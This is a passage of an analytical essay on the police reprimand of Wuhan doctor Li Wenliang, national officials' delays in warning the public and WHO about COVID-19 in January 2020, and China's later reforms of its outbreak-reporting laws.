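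The hospital treated Ai more harshly. Late on 1 January, the head of its supervision department told her to come in the next morning. When she did, she said, a manager accused her of spreading rumours and lacking discipline, and said that the hospital's leaders could no longer hold their heads up at meetings. She had to tell the more than 200 people in her department, one at a time, to say nothing about the disease, even to their husbands. She had to do this in person or by telephone, not in a group message. Leaders at another Wuhan hospital gave similar instructions for passing on the narrow case criteria, which suggests that managers did not want written evidence.

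### The letter of 3 January

Police at the Zhongnan Road station contacted Li at about 1.30 p.m. on 3 January, according to the inquiry, and he went there with a colleague. Officer Hu Guifang and an auxiliary questioned him and drew up a letter of reprimand. He left with a copy about an hour after the police first contacted him. Caixin's *More Wuhan Doctors Say They Faced Official Backlash Over Virus Warnings* (2020) reports that police scolded him in the middle of the night, probably confusing this visit with the hospital's questioning. Li described only being called in to sign the letter, though other reports say the police detained him.

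The letter, as translated by Human Rights in China, accuses Li of seriously disrupting social order by making "untrue statements" about seven cases of SARS. The police asked whether he could stop his illegal behaviour, and he wrote "Yes". They then warned him that the law would punish him if he was stubborn and carried on, and asked whether he understood. He wrote "Understood" and put his fingerprint on both answers.

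The legal basis for the reprimand was weak. The letter cites China's law on public security penalties, which lets police punish minor offences without a trial, but does not name an article. The Library of Congress' *FALQs* (2020), a legal explainer, identifies the relevant article as article 25, which forbids "intentionally disturbing the public order" by spreading rumours or false reports of an epidemic, and allows up to ten days' detention, a fine or both. A Chinese law professor argued that Li's message was not a rumour, even if it was not exactly accurate, and that he had not intended to spread one.

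The form of the punishment was also doubtful. The law allows four penalties: a warning, a fine, detention and the loss of a licence. Other laws let police reprimand particular groups, such as petitioners and some juvenile offenders, but this one gives them no general power to do so. For a formal warning, the police would have had to follow set procedures, and Li would have had a right of appeal. China's Supreme People's Court appears to have held in other cases that nobody can challenge a police reprimand in court, because it is not a penalty. The reprimand was therefore harder to contest than the penalties in the law, though it was milder. Li told Caixin that he did not plan to contest it because he did not want trouble with the police.

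### The eight "rumourmongers"

The police notice of 1 January concerned people who had posted or forwarded "fake news without verification", as translated in Radio Free Asia's *Police in China's Wuhan Move to Quash 'Rumors' About Virus Outbreak* (2020). It said officers had already summoned eight of them and handled their cases according to law. The police did not say that all eight were doctors, as The Diplomat (2020) points out. Yet Fortune (2020), like many other outlets, describes Li as one of eight doctors detained by the authorities. He is unlikely to have been one of the eight, because the notice was issued before police reprimanded him.

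| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan Central Hospital questions Li |
| 1 January 2020 | Police announce that they have summoned and dealt with eight people |
| 2 January | State television broadcasts the announcement; the hospital reprimands Ai |
| Around 2 January | Police question Liu Wen, a neurologist at another Wuhan hospital |
| 3 January | Li signs the letter of reprimand |

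Li said he did not know whether he was one of the eight. He probably was not, because the notice describes cases that the police had already handled, and the inquiry mentions no contact between him and the police before 3 January. The case for including him is that a screenshot of his message circulated more widely than any other post. Ai was not one of the eight either, since she never had to answer to the police. If the notice was accurate, the police dealt with at least ten people, because they questioned both Li and Liu after it was issued.

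On 28 January the Supreme People's Court published an article criticising the punishments, according to Sixth Tone's *‘Rumormonger’ Doctor Who Raised the Alarm Says He Has Coronavirus*. The Wuhan police answered the next day that they had only "educated and criticized" the eight, and had not warned, fined or detained anyone. By that account, state television had told the whole country about the punishment of people who had received no formal penalty.

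### Illness and death

On 6 January Li treated an 82-year-old eye patient, who developed a fever the next day. He had not worn protective equipment at first. "The patient had no symptoms, so I got careless," he said in The New York Times' *He Warned of Coronavirus. Here’s What He Told Us Before He Died*. When members of the patient's family also developed fevers, he concluded that the disease was spreading between people. His own fever began on 10 January, the day before the city's health commission announced that no medical staff were ill. His hospital could not test for the virus until 27 January, and Li received his first positive result on 31 January.

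Li was famous by then. In late January he gave an anonymous interview to Beijing Youth Daily, in which he acknowledged that "confirmed SARS" was inaccurate. He then identified himself on the social media site Weibo and posted the letter of reprimand.

State media reported Li's death on the evening of 6 February. The hospital then said that doctors were still trying to save him, and later announced that he had died at 2.58 a.m. on 7 February. Medical records obtained by The New York Times show that he went into cardiac arrest at around 7.20 p.m. on 6 February and that a heart scan at about 9.10 p.m. found no heartbeat. A colleague who was there said that the hospital's leaders pressed for a last-resort life-support machine to show the public that they had spared no effort. The newspaper found no evidence that his care had been compromised.

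Two topics soon trended on Weibo before censors removed them. In one, users demanded an apology from the Wuhan government, and in the other they called for freedom of speech, according to Michigan Public (2020). People also reversed Li's answers to the police, posting "can't" and "don't understand".

That afternoon, the National Supervisory Commission, China's top anti-corruption body, announced that it would send investigators to Wuhan. The Party's Central Committee had approved the inquiry, which briefly gave newspapers some protection to cover the story, according to China Media Project's *The Li Wenliang Storm* (2020). The Economic Observer asked the authorities on its front page to clear Li's name. Much of the other coverage avoided the subject of the police and presented him as a medic who had sacrificed himself.

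### The report of 19 March

The investigators reached Wuhan on 8 February, collected more than 240 documents and published their report on 19 March. They found that Li had not meant to disturb public order, though he had forwarded unchecked information, some of it inaccurate. They called the letter of reprimand improper and the police procedure irregular. Two officers' names appeared on the letter, but Hu had signed for both, and the second officer had not been in the room. The investigators advised Wuhan's supervisory authorities to see that the police revoked the letter, held those responsible to account and published the outcome.

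Within hours, the Wuhan police withdrew the letter and apologised to Li's family, as Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020) reports. Yang Li, the station's deputy head, received a demerit for misapplying the law and supervising staff poorly. Hu received a lighter penalty, a warning, for breaking procedure.

The China Project's *CCP report on death of Dr. Li Wenliang scapegoats Wuhan police* says the report did not explain which law the police had misapplied and placed all the responsibility on local officials. Index on Censorship published a similar complaint that punishing two police officers did nothing about the censorship behind the case.

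The larger omission is that the report does not say who ordered the police to pursue rumours. It says only that they acted under the city's "work arrangements" for controlling the outbreak, which implies that the instruction came from above the station. The investigators were well placed to trace it, because they interviewed people from Wuhan's Party committee, city government, propaganda department and internet regulator, but they published nothing about what those people said. They also did not discuss the eight people in the notice of 1 January or the decision to put the notice on national television.

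Hu Xijin, then editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, defended the narrow scope, arguing that the team's job was to investigate Li's case and not Wuhan's whole early response, which he expected the state to examine later. That describes the team's task fairly, but where the police's order came from was surely part of Li's case.

In an interview published with the report, the head of the inquiry accused "hostile forces" of turning Li into a hero who opposed the system, and stressed that he was a Party member. The authorities had already commended him for his work in the epidemic, and in April they declared him a martyr. Many commenters on his Weibo page were angry about the findings. "Is it that hard to admit you're wrong?" one asked, according to South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*.

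### A warning meant for classmates

China Daily's *Did China detain Dr Li Wenliang and other whistle-blowers?* (2020) says that Li was not a whistleblower and that Zhang Jixian, the respiratory specialist, was the first to report the disease. Both points are largely right, though the article uses them to play down the reprimand. Li also said he did not deserve to be called a whistleblower: "I didn't think that much at the time." Unlike Jiang Yanyong, who in 2003 sent the media a signed statement contradicting the health minister, Li accused nobody and was at first angry that his messages had leaked.

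Zhang's reports stayed within official channels, whereas Li's leaked messages and the health commission's notices gave the public an early warning. South China Morning Post's *Dr Li Wenliang* mentions one person in Wuhan who saw the screenshot of Li's messages and bought masks before they ran short. The official inquiry credited Li's messages with drawing attention to the epidemic.

### The effect on other doctors

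Police also contacted at least two other doctors. Liu Wen had told colleagues in a work group to stay away from the area around the market. He said his employer questioned him the next day and the police had him sign a statement around 2 January. He kept treating patients but told Caixin he felt a lot of pressure at work. Xie Linka, of Wuhan Union Hospital, said that after screenshots of her message appeared elsewhere, police phoned to warn her against spreading "false information".

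The best evidence of silencing comes from Ai. She did not even tell her husband about the reprimand until 20 January, when Zhong Nanshan announced that the virus spread between people. She said she regretted keeping quiet and would have told everyone if she had known what was coming. Censors removed her interview within three hours of its publication in March, but readers kept it circulating in emoji and ancient scripts.

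More than 230 of Wuhan Central Hospital's 4,000 medical staff caught the disease, the highest rate of any hospital in the city. Caixin's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor ‘Inappropriate,’ Investigator Says* (2020) attributes this partly to officials restricting information. The hospital was only a few kilometres from the market, so its staff may also have seen more infected patients early on. Ai believed that her emergency department suffered less than others because she had alerted it. But about 40 of its more than 200 staff fell ill, a higher proportion than in the hospital as a whole. Emergency staff were also more exposed than most.

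The police announcement probably frightened some doctors who had not been in trouble themselves, since state television had broadcast it nationwide. But hospitals were also ordering their staff to keep quiet, so it is hard to show that the announcement itself silenced them. Neither the announcement nor the orders stopped doctors from reporting to their superiors. Within about a week of signing the letter, Li told his hospital's managers about the eye patient with the suspicious fever.

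## What Beijing knew in January 2020 and what it told the world

Wuhan kept most of its cases out of the national database, so officials in Beijing could plausibly say that the city had misled them. Huang largely accepts this, arguing that local officials filtered the reports and left the central government unclear about how the virus was spreading. But national bodies soon had information of their own, including the virus's genome, and were slow to release it.

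### Orders to the laboratories

One national institute may have been warned before China CDC. By 27 December 2019, the private company Vision Medicals had pieced together most of the genome of a new coronavirus. It shared its data with Wuhan officials and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a state research body, according to the Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020), an investigation based on interviews, internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings. Swaine's *Chinese Crisis Decision Making* (2020) notes that it is unclear whether the academy did anything with the data.

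According to Swaine, China CDC director Gao Fu saw the leaked notices on social media on 30 December and asked the head of Wuhan's disease-control centre why the city had reported nothing through the direct reporting system for so many days. This supports the claim that Wuhan left Beijing uninformed in December. But national officials knew about the outbreak from the night of 30 December, and their experts were in Wuhan the next day.

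National officials then began restricting what scientists could publish. On 1 January an NHC official told the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading coronavirus laboratory, not to release any data, results or conclusions about the outbreak, according to the Oxford University Press chronology. The same day, a Hubei health official ordered a genomics company to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had. On 3 January the NHC sent a confidential notice ordering laboratories across the country to destroy their samples or hand them over to designated institutes, and to publish nothing about the virus without permission.

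NHC officials later said that they were protecting laboratory safety. Chinese law does require approval for experiments on dangerous new viruses, and moving samples out of commercial laboratories was a sensible precaution, but a ban on publishing a genome, which is only data, does not make a laboratory safer. The NHC also said that it had asked four state laboratories to identify the virus at the same time so that it could compare their results. That is a better explanation and could justify a short delay.

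### The genome

Laboratories in other countries needed the genome to design tests and check whether their own patients had the same disease. The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequenced it by 2 January, China CDC by 3 January and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences early on 5 January. This was fast, since scientists had needed months to identify the SARS virus. But none of the three published the sequence for another week.

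Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist whose team worked at the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center, also had the genome on 5 January, from a patient at Wuhan Central Hospital. He submitted it to GenBank, a public database in the United States, where it awaited review. He warned the NHC that the virus resembled SARS and was probably infectious, and his centre recommended precautions in public places. The NHC received this warning from outside Wuhan on the same day that the city announced 59 cases and said there was no clear evidence of spread between people.

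The Wall Street Journal reported on 8 January that scientists had found a new coronavirus, and Chinese state media confirmed it the next day. On 11 January Zhang's team published the genome on virological.org, a website where researchers share early findings. According to the Associated Press, the three state institutes worked overnight to prepare their own sequences and published them on 12 January. That day the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

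The Congressional Research Service notes that the reason for the closure was unclear. Three people told the Associated Press that Zhang's publication had angered China CDC officials. The timing and the NHC's earlier ban make a connection likely, but no document explaining the closure has become public.

On 8 January airport officers in Thailand stopped a traveller from Wuhan who had a fever, and by the next day the virologist Supaporn Wacharapluesadee had part of the virus's sequence. She could not find a match because China had not yet published the genome. After Zhang published it, she found that her sequence matched it exactly. WHO published its first test protocol on 13 January, two days after Zhang's release, so an earlier release would probably have brought tests sooner.

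People inside the system gave mostly professional reasons for the delay. China CDC promoted staff based on their papers in prestigious journals, and some of its researchers reportedly wanted to publish first. Its experts also distrusted the Wuhan institute's findings and wanted to check them. Caution was reasonable because China CDC's chief virologist had wrongly blamed SARS on chlamydia in 2003, but it is a less convincing reason for waiting beyond 5 January, by which time three state laboratories had independently sequenced the virus. None of these explanations involves a political meeting, although the delay overlapped with Wuhan's city sessions.

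### Unannounced emergency levels

China CDC raised its internal emergency response to Level II, the second-highest, on 6 January, the day the city sessions opened. Huang dates the change to 5 January. Its staff began designing test kits and drafting guidelines for laboratories. The agency could not issue public warnings on its own authority, and it did not tell many of its employees about the new level.

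The Politburo Standing Committee met the next day, and state media reports on the meeting did not mention the outbreak. But on 15 February the Party released a speech in which Xi Jinping said he had "raised a demand" at the meeting for prevention and control of the new pneumonia. Nobody has published what he asked for. Huang infers from leaks and later policy that Xi wanted officials to contain the disease without spoiling the Lunar New Year holiday.

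If Xi's account is accurate, the leadership knew about the outbreak 13 days before he spoke about it publicly. The only direct evidence is his recollection, and by February he had good reason to show that he had been in charge from the start. His account also does not show how serious he thought the outbreak was. People's Daily, the Party newspaper that officials read for signs of the leaders' priorities, printed nothing about the outbreak until 21 January, and Xi made a state visit to Myanmar on 17 and 18 January.

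### The teleconference of 14 January

Thailand confirmed its first case on 13 January, and Beijing could not attribute that case to unreliable figures from Wuhan. On 14 January Ma Xiaowei, the head of the NHC, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. As a vice-minister in April 2003, Ma had insisted that his count of 22 SARS cases in Beijing was correct. Kang (2020), in *China Confronts COVID-19*, a collection of Associated Press investigations, describes a memo of the teleconference. An anonymous medical source supplied the memo, and two other people familiar with the teleconference confirmed its contents.

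According to the memo, Ma called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS. He said that clusters of cases suggested the virus could spread between people, and that every locality had to prepare for a pandemic. The call was meant to pass on instructions from Xi, Premier Li Keqiang and Vice-Premier Sun Chunlan. The memo does not include those instructions, but officials wrote it at the time, so it is better evidence than Xi's speech that the top leaders were involved by mid-January.

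On 15 January the NHC sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions, marked as not for public disclosure. It ordered officials to look for suspected cases, hospitals to open fever clinics, and medical staff to wear protective gear. China CDC moved to Level I, its highest emergency level, without announcing it. It put Li Qun, the head of its emergency centre, in charge of a group preparing emergency plans. The same day, Li told state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low.

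The public and private messages differed less on the science than on the response. Wuhan's health commission said publicly on 15 January that it could not rule out limited spread between people, and Ma's memo said only that such spread was possible. Huang thinks Ma's remarks show that the NHC still did not understand the outbreak. But health officials were privately preparing for a pandemic, while the public had little reason to change its plans. In Wuhan, 40,000 families went ahead with their banquet on 18 January. That day the NHC told provinces in a confidential document that more patients had no link to the market and that the outbreak was spreading. It did not publish the document until 22 January.

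On 20 January, Zhong Nanshan confirmed on television that the virus spread between people, and Xi made his first public comments on the outbreak. The Associated Press estimated that more than 3,000 people caught the virus in the six days between the teleconference and these announcements.

Some experts think the government behaved reasonably. Ray Yip, a former head of the US disease-control agency's office in China, told the reporters that officials "may not have said the right thing, but they were doing the right thing". Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, warned that a false alarm can make the public less willing to listen next time. These are fair arguments for waiting for clear evidence, but they do not justify telling the public that the risk was low while hospitals were preparing for a high one. A warning would also have let families avoid crowds before there was proof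 that the virus spread easily.

In the memo, Ma made clear that social stability was a priority in the lead-up to the national two sessions in March, but he did not give the sessions as a reason for withholding a warning. Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, suggested that the sessions may have encouraged leaders to wait, but he called this a guess.

### Local and central blame

The evidence against Wuhan officials is strongest for late December and early January. Bulletins obtained by the Associated Press show that China CDC registered no cases reported by local officials between 5 and 17 January. An employee said that the lack of new cases, along with an unusual protein on the virus, led some China CDC researchers to think the virus did not spread easily. Visiting experts also did not receive the figures on infected hospital staff. By hiding cases, Wuhan probably made its reassurances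 more believable in Beijing.

Beijing may also have missed information that reached it. Yuen Kwok-yung, a microbiologist at the University of Hong Kong, led a team in the southern city of Shenzhen that found the virus in six members of one family. He later said he had informed disease-control centres at every level, including the national one. Kang dates the finding to 12 January and notes that the internal bulletins omitted it. But the Oxford University Press chronology dates Yuen's urgent messages to 16 January, and Huang dates them to the night of 17 January. If the later dates are right, a bulletin of 17 January could easily have left them out. The reporters could not tell whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them.

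Swaine concludes that central authorities took part in controlling information, but doubts they deliberately covered up the outbreak. He suggests that strict diagnostic rules, the need for approval at each level and a wish for expert consensus may better explain the delay. His essay appeared a day before the Associated Press published its findings on the genome. Those findings show that national scientists had strong evidence of a SARS-like virus by 5 January, though they don't prove a deliberate cover-up either.

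Both local and national officials therefore contributed to the delay. Wuhan's officials bear most of the responsibility for the missing cases, while national officials were responsible for the publication ban from 1 January and for most of the delay in releasing the genome. After the teleconference, national officials also knew enough to give a stronger warning, even without more information from Wuhan.

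### The duty to notify WHO

Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event once news of it reaches the national level. Only then does the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO of a possible international emergency begin. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of a review that WHO's member states requested, explains that an event qualifies if it meets at least two of four conditions:

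- it has a serious effect on public health
- it is unusual or unexpected
- it carries a significant risk of spreading to other countries
- it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade

A cluster of severe, unexplained pneumonia with test results pointing to a SARS-like virus arguably met the first two by 31 December. If the 48 hours began when Gao learned of the outbreak late on 30 December, China had until late on 2 January to notify WHO. It first gave WHO details on 3 January, when it reported 44 cases, so by this count it was about a day late.

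But WHO had already learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a news report on the disease-alert website ProMED, an email from Taiwan, and Wuhan's public statement. The Congressional Research Service concludes that China may never have notified WHO on its own initiative, as Article 6 of the regulations requires. Another article gives governments 24 hours to answer when WHO asks them to verify an event. A senior WHO official dated WHO's request to China to 1 January, which would make China's answer late, but the Independent Panel dates the formal request to 3 January, which would make the answer prompt.

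China more clearly fell short of its duty to keep sending WHO "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information after notification, including laboratory results where possible. The table shows when national bodies had important information and when WHO received it.

| Information | When national bodies had it | What WHO received |
|---|---|---|
| An outbreak of unexplained pneumonia | 30 December | First details on 3 January, after it had asked |
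| Genetic evidence of a new coronavirus | 2 to 3 January | A briefing on 9 January |
| The full genome | 2 to 5 January | The sequence on 11 or 12 January |
| Possible spread between people, and a need to prepare for a pandemic | 14 January | Word on 15 January that the risk of sustained spread was low |
| A cluster of infected hospital staff | 19 January | An account during its visit of 20 to 21 January |

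WHO staff were privately frustrated with China. In recordings obtained by the Associated Press, Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said that officials shared news 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. Michael Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, compared the situation to SARS and complained that he had no breakdown of patients by age, sex or place. In public, WHO praised China's openness, apparently to encourage it to share more. WHO cannot punish a government for withholding information or investigate in a country without that country's consent. WHO declined to answer questions about the recordings without seeing them, and the Associated Press did not share them, to protect its sources.

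The Independent Panel said it was not trying to assign blame. It praised Wuhan's doctors for noticing the outbreak and criticised the regulations for slowing the response. It thought WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus spread between people until evidence showed otherwise. The panel's *Second report on progress* (2021) was more direct about China and concluded that "local and national health authorities" could have acted more forcefully in January. In *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the panel added that information about cases had not been available quickly enough and that some of the rules on sharing it were too vague. China could therefore have followed some of the rules and still told WHO too little.

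### China's defence and the missing data

China's government says that it met all its obligations. In April 2025, the State Council Information Office published a white paper, *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing*. According to the white paper, China updated WHO regularly from 3 January, identified the virus on 8 January, briefed WHO on 9 January and submitted the genome on 12 January. The white paper presents this as timely and open, and claims that the international community widely agrees.

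These dates make China look faster than it was. Dating the identification of the virus to 8 January implies that the government told WHO within a day, but its own laboratories had the full genome up to six days earlier. The 8 January date has some justification, because finding a virus in patients does not prove that it made them ill, and China CDC did not isolate the virus until about 7 January. But other countries could have used the sequence while that work continued. The white paper's section on information sharing does not mention Zhang's team, which released the sequence before the government did.

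The white paper also criticises the US response, and other evidence partly supports that criticism. The Independent Panel called February 2020 a "lost month" because most governments did little after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. China also shared information much faster than it had during SARS. Neither point explains the publication ban or the mid-January reassurances.

The dispute over missing data was still going on in June 2025, when an advisory group of independent experts set up by WHO reported on the origins of the virus. According to WHO (2025), China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The group thought the evidence best supported an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident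 (*Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, 2025). It had also asked Germany and the United States for information and had not received everything it needed.

The NHC rejected part of the report and blamed "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). The white paper had already declared that research on the virus's origins in China was finished. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the group's original 27 members wrote that how the virus reached people would remain uncertain until they had more data. A political meeting might explain a few weeks of silence but not years of refusing to share records, for which fear of blame for the pandemic is a more likely reason.

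### What earlier action might have saved

The best-known estimates of the delay's effect come from a model by Lai and colleagues, which simulated the spread of the virus using data on travel between Chinese cities. The model estimated how many fewer cases China would have had by the end of February 2020 if its control measures had begun earlier. The measures included travel restrictions, social distancing, and finding and isolating patients early. Kang reports the result for starting one week earlier, and Huang reports the result for two weeks. The dates in the table are counted back from the Wuhan lockdown of 23 January, although the measures did not all begin that day.

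| Measures begin | Fewer cases in China | What national officials knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January, one week earlier | About 66 percent | The virus had reached Thailand, and the NHC had told provinces to prepare for a pandemic |
| 9 January, two weeks earlier | About 86 percent | The disease came from a new coronavirus related to SARS, but Wuhan was reporting no new cases |
| 2 January, three weeks earlier | About 95 percent | A few dozen people were ill, and one state laboratory had just decoded the genome |

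The figures follow from how quickly the epidemic was growing. Each additional week removes roughly 60 percent or more of the remaining cases, which implies that infections were growing by a factor of about 2.5 to 3 each week. The Associated Press found similar growth in China CDC's later data, with infections roughly tripling in the week before the state laboratories published the genome.

The 95 percent estimate is of little use for judging officials, because it assumes they would have imposed severe restrictions over a few dozen cases, before anyone had a reliable test. The one-week estimate is more realistic, since the NHC had already held its teleconference by 16 January. But even that estimate assumes the full set of measures, including the travel restrictions. An honest public warning alone would have achieved less.

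Other models produce different estimates. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review, cites one in which control measures could have prevented up to 98.9 percent of infections by 23 February. *China's Fight Against COVID-19* cites another in which five more days of delay would have tripled the epidemic, which implies faster growth than Lai and colleagues found. Each estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly the virus spread and how well people followed the rules.

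Lai and colleagues' percentages also apply only to cases in China. If China had acted earlier, fewer infected travellers would have left the country and other governments would have had more time to prepare. But most of those governments did little with the weeks they had in February, so the effect on the whole pandemic is much harder to estimate.

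## Reporting reforms from 2020 to 2026

In two speeches on 5 and 14 February 2020, while Wuhan was under lockdown, Xi Jinping gave the official account of what had gone wrong. He called the epidemic a major test of China's system of government. He also admitted that officials in some places had acted in confusion or reversed their own orders within a day, according to Dali Yang's 2026 paper on the reforms. As a remedy, he called for shoring up weak links, plugging loopholes and strengthening weak capacities, a slogan that CGTN's *Xi Jinping calls for improving law-based epidemic control* (2020) relayed to foreign readers.

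The slogan referred to weak links and loopholes, which are faults in a mechanism, but not to local leaders' reasons for hiding an outbreak. Yang argues that it turned attention from political incentives to technical repair. In the 5 February speech, two days before Li Wenliang died, Xi also told officials to crack down on people who made up or spread rumours about the epidemic.

### Five years from draft to law

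By the end of April 2020, the NPC's Standing Committee had a plan to write or revise 17 laws by the end of 2021 and to update 13 more later. It dealt with animals and laboratories first and the reporting rules last.

| Measure | First draft or reading | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on eating wild land animals | February 2020 | 24 February 2020 | 24 February 2020 |
| Biosecurity Law | October 2019 | October 2020 | April 2021 |
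| Revised Infectious Diseases Law | October 2020 | 30 April 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
| Public Health Emergency Response Law | September 2024 | 12 September 2025 | 1 November 2025 |

The Biosecurity Law was only partly a response to COVID-19, since legislators had begun discussing it before the outbreak. It covers laboratory safety, genetic resources and invasive species as well as epidemics, and requires better surveillance, warning and reporting. It also made biosecurity part of national security, which gives leaders more reason to attend to disease control but may also make officials more inclined to treat an outbreak as sensitive information.

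The NHC published its draft revision of the Infectious Diseases Law in October 2020, less than nine months after the Wuhan lockdown began. The draft already had most of the important provisions. *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* (Yang and Li, 2024), a commentary by two Chinese legal scholars, lists a two-hour deadline for reporting new diseases online and a power for county governments to issue warnings. According to Dali Yang, the draft also banned interference with reports and protected people who made them lawfully. The drafters therefore knew early what needed fixing, but the legislature took almost five more years to enact the revision.

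For much of that time China followed zero-COVID, a policy of eliminating every outbreak with lockdowns and mass testing, which it abandoned in December 2022. In January 2021 the State Council asked for more work on the draft, and a year later the NHC was still adding lessons from the epidemic. Dali Yang argues that the government could not settle the law while its methods of fighting the virus kept changing, and that zero-COVID, its collapse and the 2022 Party congress occupied the leadership. He adds that the policy's legitimacy depended on a story of success, which discouraged a close look at the first weeks in Wuhan. The State Council approved a new draft in July 2023, seven months after the policy ended, which fits both explanations.

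Yang also suggests that China slowed the final stage so that the law would match WHO's Pandemic Agreement, whose negotiators finished their text two weeks before the vote in Beijing. The timing fits, but the official explanations of the bill mention only the need to match other Chinese laws.

In October 2023, Wang Hesheng, a vice-minister of health, presented the bill to legislators as a response to shortcomings that COVID-19 had exposed in surveillance and warning, treatment, and emergency supplies. Wang did not mention officials who had withheld cases. But the bill forbade anyone to interfere with a report, and its drafters probably included that ban because people had interfered.

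### A new administration

Wang also headed the National Disease Control and Prevention Administration (NDCPA), which the government had opened in May 2021 to give disease control more authority. The NDCPA ranks just below a ministry and sits under the NHC, whose disease control and public-health inspection duties it took over. It has 170 administrative posts, compared with the NHC's 464.

China CDC had never been able to give orders to local disease-control centres. Under Article 10 of the revised Infectious Diseases Law, the new administration leads the professional work of centres at every level. But local governments still pay for disease control in their areas, so the head of a city's centre still depends on the city for money. The law also keeps outbreak reporting under "territorial management", the principle that each government is responsible for its own territory.

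The reorganisation was also slow to reach the provinces. Vice-Premier Sun Chunlan told officials to keep the old arrangements during the transition to avoid disrupting zero-COVID. Hubei opened its provincial bureau in May 2023, and national officials announced in September 2024 that every level had finished reorganising.

### Two hours, online

Wuhan's hospitals bypassed the direct reporting system in December 2019, and the old law did not punish hospitals for doing so. Under Article 45 of the revised law, a hospital or any member of its staff on duty must report a new disease, or a sudden disease of unknown cause, through the online system within two hours.

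The Public Health Emergency Response Law sets the same deadline for health emergencies in general and lets a hospital report by telephone or fax only if it has no online access. Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025) notes that the duty covers potential as well as actual emergencies, so a hospital cannot wait until it is certain before reporting.

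After an online report of an unexplained disease, the local disease-control centre has two hours to check it and inform the local health authorities and the centre above it. Those authorities must then immediately tell their own government, the next level up and the national bodies. The sequence should take about four hours, which is no faster than the 2003 Regulations required, but staff in Beijing can now see the online entry before any local official has approved it.

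Testing laboratories now also have a two-hour deadline, but they report to the local disease-control centre rather than online. This rule would have applied to Vision Medicals, which had most of the new coronavirus's genome by 27 December 2019.

Both laws forbid any organisation or individual to interfere with a report. This appears to outlaw extra approvals like those that Hubei's health commission imposed on 12 January 2020. It would also prohibit deleting a case from the database.

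The penalties are heavier for hospitals than for the governments that might pressure them. A hospital that hides an outbreak faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and can lose its licence in a serious case, and the staff responsible can lose theirs. Under Article 100 of the Infectious Diseases Law, a local government receives an order to correct the fault and a notice of criticism. Its leaders face personal sanctions only in serious cases.

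Article 56 of the Response Law is stricter because it provides for sanctions against responsible leaders without that condition. But Article 2 gives priority to the Infectious Diseases Law wherever that law has specific rules on major epidemics, so a mayor who had hidden an epidemic could argue that the milder article applies.

The deadline also still starts only when somebody recognises a disease as new or unexplained. A firmer deadline would not have helped the doctors in the 2016 Anhui test who had never heard of the procedure for unexplained pneumonia. Article 44 is more promising because it requires the authorities to collect diagnoses and laboratory results automatically from hospitals' computer systems. If that works, Beijing could receive the data even when a doctor misses the pattern or a manager does not want to report it.

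### Acting before anyone knows the cause

The old law required State Council approval before officials could apply Class A measures, the strictest controls, to an unidentified disease. These measures were designed for plague and cholera. Approval for COVID-19 came on 20 January 2020. Legislators described unknown diseases as a focus of the revision and added them to the law's opening definition.

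Under Article 65, a government at county level or above can now apply Class A measures to a new or unexplained disease as soon as it judges them necessary. It reports the decision at the same time to the government above it, which can change or cancel the measures. With this power, Wuhan could have isolated patients and monitored their contacts from 31 December 2019, without waiting for laboratories to agree on a virus. Closing off a large city would still have needed the State Council's approval.

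Dali Yang calls this article perhaps the most direct legal correction of the hesitation in Wuhan. It removes a good reason for waiting, but it uses "may" rather than "must", so a city government that wants to avoid alarm before a political meeting can still decide the measures are unnecessary.

### Who can tell the public

When a disease breaks out, Article 57 requires the disease-control department of the county, city or province to publish the disease's name, how far it has spread, and the numbers of confirmed cases, suspected cases and deaths. The NDCPA does so for outbreaks that cross provincial borders. A future mayor therefore could not argue, as Wuhan's did in January 2020, that the law stopped the city from releasing information without permission.

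The new law requires departments to publish suspected cases. Wuhan's announcement of 11 January 2020 gave only confirmed cases, so it would be incomplete under this law. Departments must publish "promptly and accurately", but the law sets no deadline in hours or days, so the public warning remains less tightly regulated than the report to Beijing.

The NDCPA's trial measures on epidemic warnings, issued in July 2025, distinguish three kinds of message:

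- Disease-control centres send health risk notices to the public, with advice on how people can protect themselves.
- Disease-control departments send alerts to hospitals, other departments and other regions at risk.
- Disease-control departments, through the health department, propose a formal warning to the local government, which decides whether to issue it.

The health risk notices are an improvement on January 2020, when China CDC could not issue public warnings on its own authority. Issuing a formal warning is still a political decision, but counties and cities now clearly have the authority to make it. Before the revision, two laws conflicted over who could issue a formal warning, and Yang and Li point out that an emergency plan assigned this to health departments instead.

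Yang and Li favour local control because local governments get the information first and can act without waiting for orders. They also describe local governments passing good news upward and withholding bad news for fear of the consequences. Local control will speed up a warning from a government that wants to give one, but it leaves the decision with local officials, who in Wuhan had the most to lose from a warning.

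### Hotlines, drug sales and rewards

In late 2025, the NDCPA began adding sources of information that do not depend on a hospital's formal report. In a notice of 28 November, it told provinces to let the public report signs of an outbreak through health and government hotlines, websites and WeChat accounts, with procedures for checking and responding to each report.

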